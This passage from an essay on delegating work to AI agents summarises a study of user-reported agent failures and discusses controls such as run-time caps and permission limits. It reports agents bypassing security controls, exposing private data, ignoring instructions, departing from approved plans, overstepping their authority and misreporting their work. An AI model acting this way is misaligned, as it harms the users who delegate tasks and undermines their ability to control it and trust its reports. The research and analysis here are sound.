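**Having a plan or not.** A programmer can read this agent's plan, whereas Pengi had no plan to read. But in 11.5% of the reports the agent departed from the expected course, often from a plan its user had approved. The Softbot carried out the steps its planner had chosen, but a language model's plan is text that the model may not follow, so the programmer has to compare the finished work with the plan.

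A programmer whose agent edits files on her own computer can stop it and restore the old versions. She would lose both options if it edited files on a client's server, even with the same model and instructions.

In over a third of the reports, the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), or used far more time or money than the task deserved (9.1%). An agent of any type could fail in these ways. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A Telescript permit would have ended this by capping how long the agent could run and how much computing it could use. Such caps are just as useful for an agent that stays on its user's computer, which is another reason not to choose controls by type alone.

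### Failures that users may not notice

The October 2026 study by Mittal and colleagues is also the best evidence on whether delegators should worry most about failures they can't see. Of the 163,487 posts the researchers collected, 4,367 described at least one failure. The study's 73 users judged the 23 kinds of failure from short written scenarios and tended to rate the more severe kinds as harder to notice.

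Participants rated agents that bypass security controls as the most severe, with an average of 4.24 out of 5. Agents that expose private information averaged 4.14. Agents that wrongly deny having a tool averaged only 1.83, and the user can usually see the denial on the screen.

This supports the second premise, that a delegator should choose controls based on what she can't see. It gives less support to the first, because the categories cut across types. An interface agent can leak a customer's name as easily as a collaborative one. Participants also tended to match their controls to the failure, restricting an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority and checking its work by hand after it had misreported that work.

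The link between severity and difficulty of noticing may partly reflect inexperience. Only 1 of the 14 people who judged the exposure of information had experienced it, and only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass security. Across the study, people who considered a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as more severe and harder to notice than those who had. Rare failures would therefore tend to get both ratings even if they were no better hidden than others. These failures may also seem rare because they are well hidden, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

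Users' memories are a poor guide as well. Before they saw the scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only half described a specific failure of delegation, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. Asking an agent's users what has gone wrong will therefore reveal only some of the problems.

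The sample limits what the study can show about other kinds of work. Two of the eight Reddit communities supplied 57% of the posts, and coding was the largest topic. Mittal and colleagues looked for communities about writing, research and office work, but these each had fewer than 100 members and were mostly inactive. People also choose what to post and may leave out routine failures. The language model that labelled the posts was usually right when it found a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified.

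The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced each one, so the percentages for the coding agent don't show how often each failure happens. Of the 73 participants, 45% were software engineers and about two thirds were between 25 and 34. Nearly all of them often delegated tasks to agents, so a traveller delegating a booking for the first time might well notice less than they would.
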